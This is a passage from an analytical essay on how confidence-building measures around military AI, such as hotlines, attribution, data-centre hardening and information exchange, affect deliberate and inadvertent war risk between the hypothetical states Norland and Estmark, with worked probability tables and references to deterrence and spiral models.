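| Human control of nuclear launch | Little effect | Down, mainly for states tempted to automate |
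| Hotlines and incident channels | Little effect, or up if limited strikes look safer | Down |
| Testing and operator training | Little effect | Down |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Little effect | Slightly down |
| Better attribution of attacks | Down | Down |

Hardening data centres makes it harder to reassure a rival. If Estmark buries its computing under a mountain, Norland gains less from a strike but can no longer punish Estmark by destroying that computing. Mueller accepts that a state cannot maximise both protection and vulnerability. The case for staying vulnerable looks weak for the United States. Its AI industry is large, has spare capacity in many places and belongs mostly to private companies, so even making it vulnerable enough to reassure China would be difficult.

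Openness about a programme should calm a rival that has overestimated it and alarm one that has underestimated it. Patell and Guest suggest stricter congressional oversight of AI-derived weapons in *special access programs*, which protect the Pentagon's most sensitive secrets. Such a rule might reassure China that someone was watching the weapons, but it could also lead China to think they were on the way. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because the rule would be only weak evidence that the United States was close to a decisive advantage.

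Automated retaliation makes a threat credible because no leader can lose the nerve to carry it out, but it also means that nobody can stop it after a false alarm. In the original escalation chain, commanders who believe a false alarm respond with force one time in ten. A machine that misclassified false alarms as attacks as often as commanders believe them, but always responded, would raise the inadvertent risk from 0.2 to 2 per cent a year. In the ten-year example, the total probability of war would rise from 7.1 to about 21 per cent, even if the machine deterred every preventive attack.

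Threats of sabotage can also create false alarms. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the fear of sabotage should discourage states from racing to dominance. But a state that expects sabotage may mistake a fire or failed training run for it, and retaliate against a rival that did nothing. Mazarr warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other's progress with near-paranoia. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He does not expect promises to be enough while the two countries trust each other so little, but they could provide a basis for other measures.

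Even a hotline could make a deliberate strike more likely. In the strike test, Norland was willing to accept up to a 25 per cent chance of full war if a strike would prevent half of the feared shift. If Norland expected a reliable hotline to lower the chance of escalation from 30 to 20 per cent, a strike that had seemed too dangerous would become worthwhile. This danger is probably small compared with the hotline's benefit, since a cabinet planning to bomb a nuclear-armed rival cannot rely on a telephone call to calm the rival down.

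Better *attribution*, the ability to tell who carried out an attack, should reduce both risks. Suppose Norland would gain 0.1 from secret sabotage and lose 0.3 from any retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile only if the chance that Estmark identifies Norland and retaliates is below one in three. Good attribution also helps Estmark avoid blaming Norland for a criminal's attack or a fault in Estmark's own software. Mueller considers good attribution "unequivocally desirable". But public proof of an attack may push a government to retaliate when doubt would have let it hold back. A government can reduce that pressure by presenting its evidence privately first.

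### A measure that helps one pathway and harms the other

Suppose Norland and Estmark agree to exchange detailed information about their military AI and the models behind it. Officers can recognise a software fault much sooner, which halves the inadvertent hazard. But Norland also learns that Estmark's models are further ahead than it thought, and the deliberate hazard rises by 60 per cent. The table sums the hazards over the example's ten years, in percentage points.

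| Case | Deliberate | Inadvertent | Something else | Total hazard | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 7.1% |
| Exchange affects only inadvertent risk | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.2% |
| Exchange also raises deliberate risk by 60% | 3.84 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 7.84 | 7.5% |
| The same exchange, but only for the first eight years | 2.64 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 6.84 | 6.6% |

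Measuring only false alarms would make the exchange look like a success, although it makes war more likely overall. Halving the inadvertent hazard lowers the risk of war by 1 point. The deliberate hazard is 2.4 points, so the exchange reduces the overall risk only if it raises that hazard by less than 1/2.4, or about 42 per cent.

Ending the exchange early can reverse the result, because most of the deliberate risk falls in the last two years, while the inadvertent risk is the same every year. If the two countries stopped after eight years, the total risk would be 6.6 per cent, lower than with no exchange. But Norland would remember what it had learned and might wonder what Estmark had started to hide, so the real benefit would probably be smaller.

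The decision also depends on how likely the two dangerous years are. If they never come, a ten-year exchange lowers the probability of war from 5.4 to 4.7 per cent, even with the 60 per cent increase in the risk of deliberate war. A forecaster who gives them an even chance gets 6.1 per cent with the exchange and 6.2 per cent without it, a difference too small to decide the matter.

Robert Jervis described a similar difficulty in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In his *deterrence model*, an aggressive state attacks because it thinks its opponents are weak or lack resolve, so concessions encourage it. In his *spiral model*, two states mainly want security, but each mistakes the other's defensive measures for preparations to attack, and threats make both more afraid. Firmness can therefore prevent war with an aggressive rival but provoke it with a frightened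 one, and conciliation may have the opposite effects.

The two models do not match the two pathways exactly. Inadvertent wars often fit the spiral model, because neither side wanted to fight. But a cabinet planning a preventive attack may also be acting out of fear. A threat could deter the attack by making war look worse than decline, or it could confirm the cabinet's fear that the rival is dangerous and that waiting would be a mistake. So even a government that knows it faces a risk of deliberate war needs evidence about what the other side fears and wants before it chooses between threats and reassurance.

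That evidence will often be poor, which favours measures that do little harm if the diagnosis is wrong. Spare computing capacity and training officers to question warnings are useful whether the rival is frightened or aggressive, and neither helps a state attack anyone. The value of threatening sabotage depends much more on the diagnosis. Such threats might slow China down if it is trying to seize a decisive lead, but they give it another reason to race if it is racing mainly because it fears the United States.
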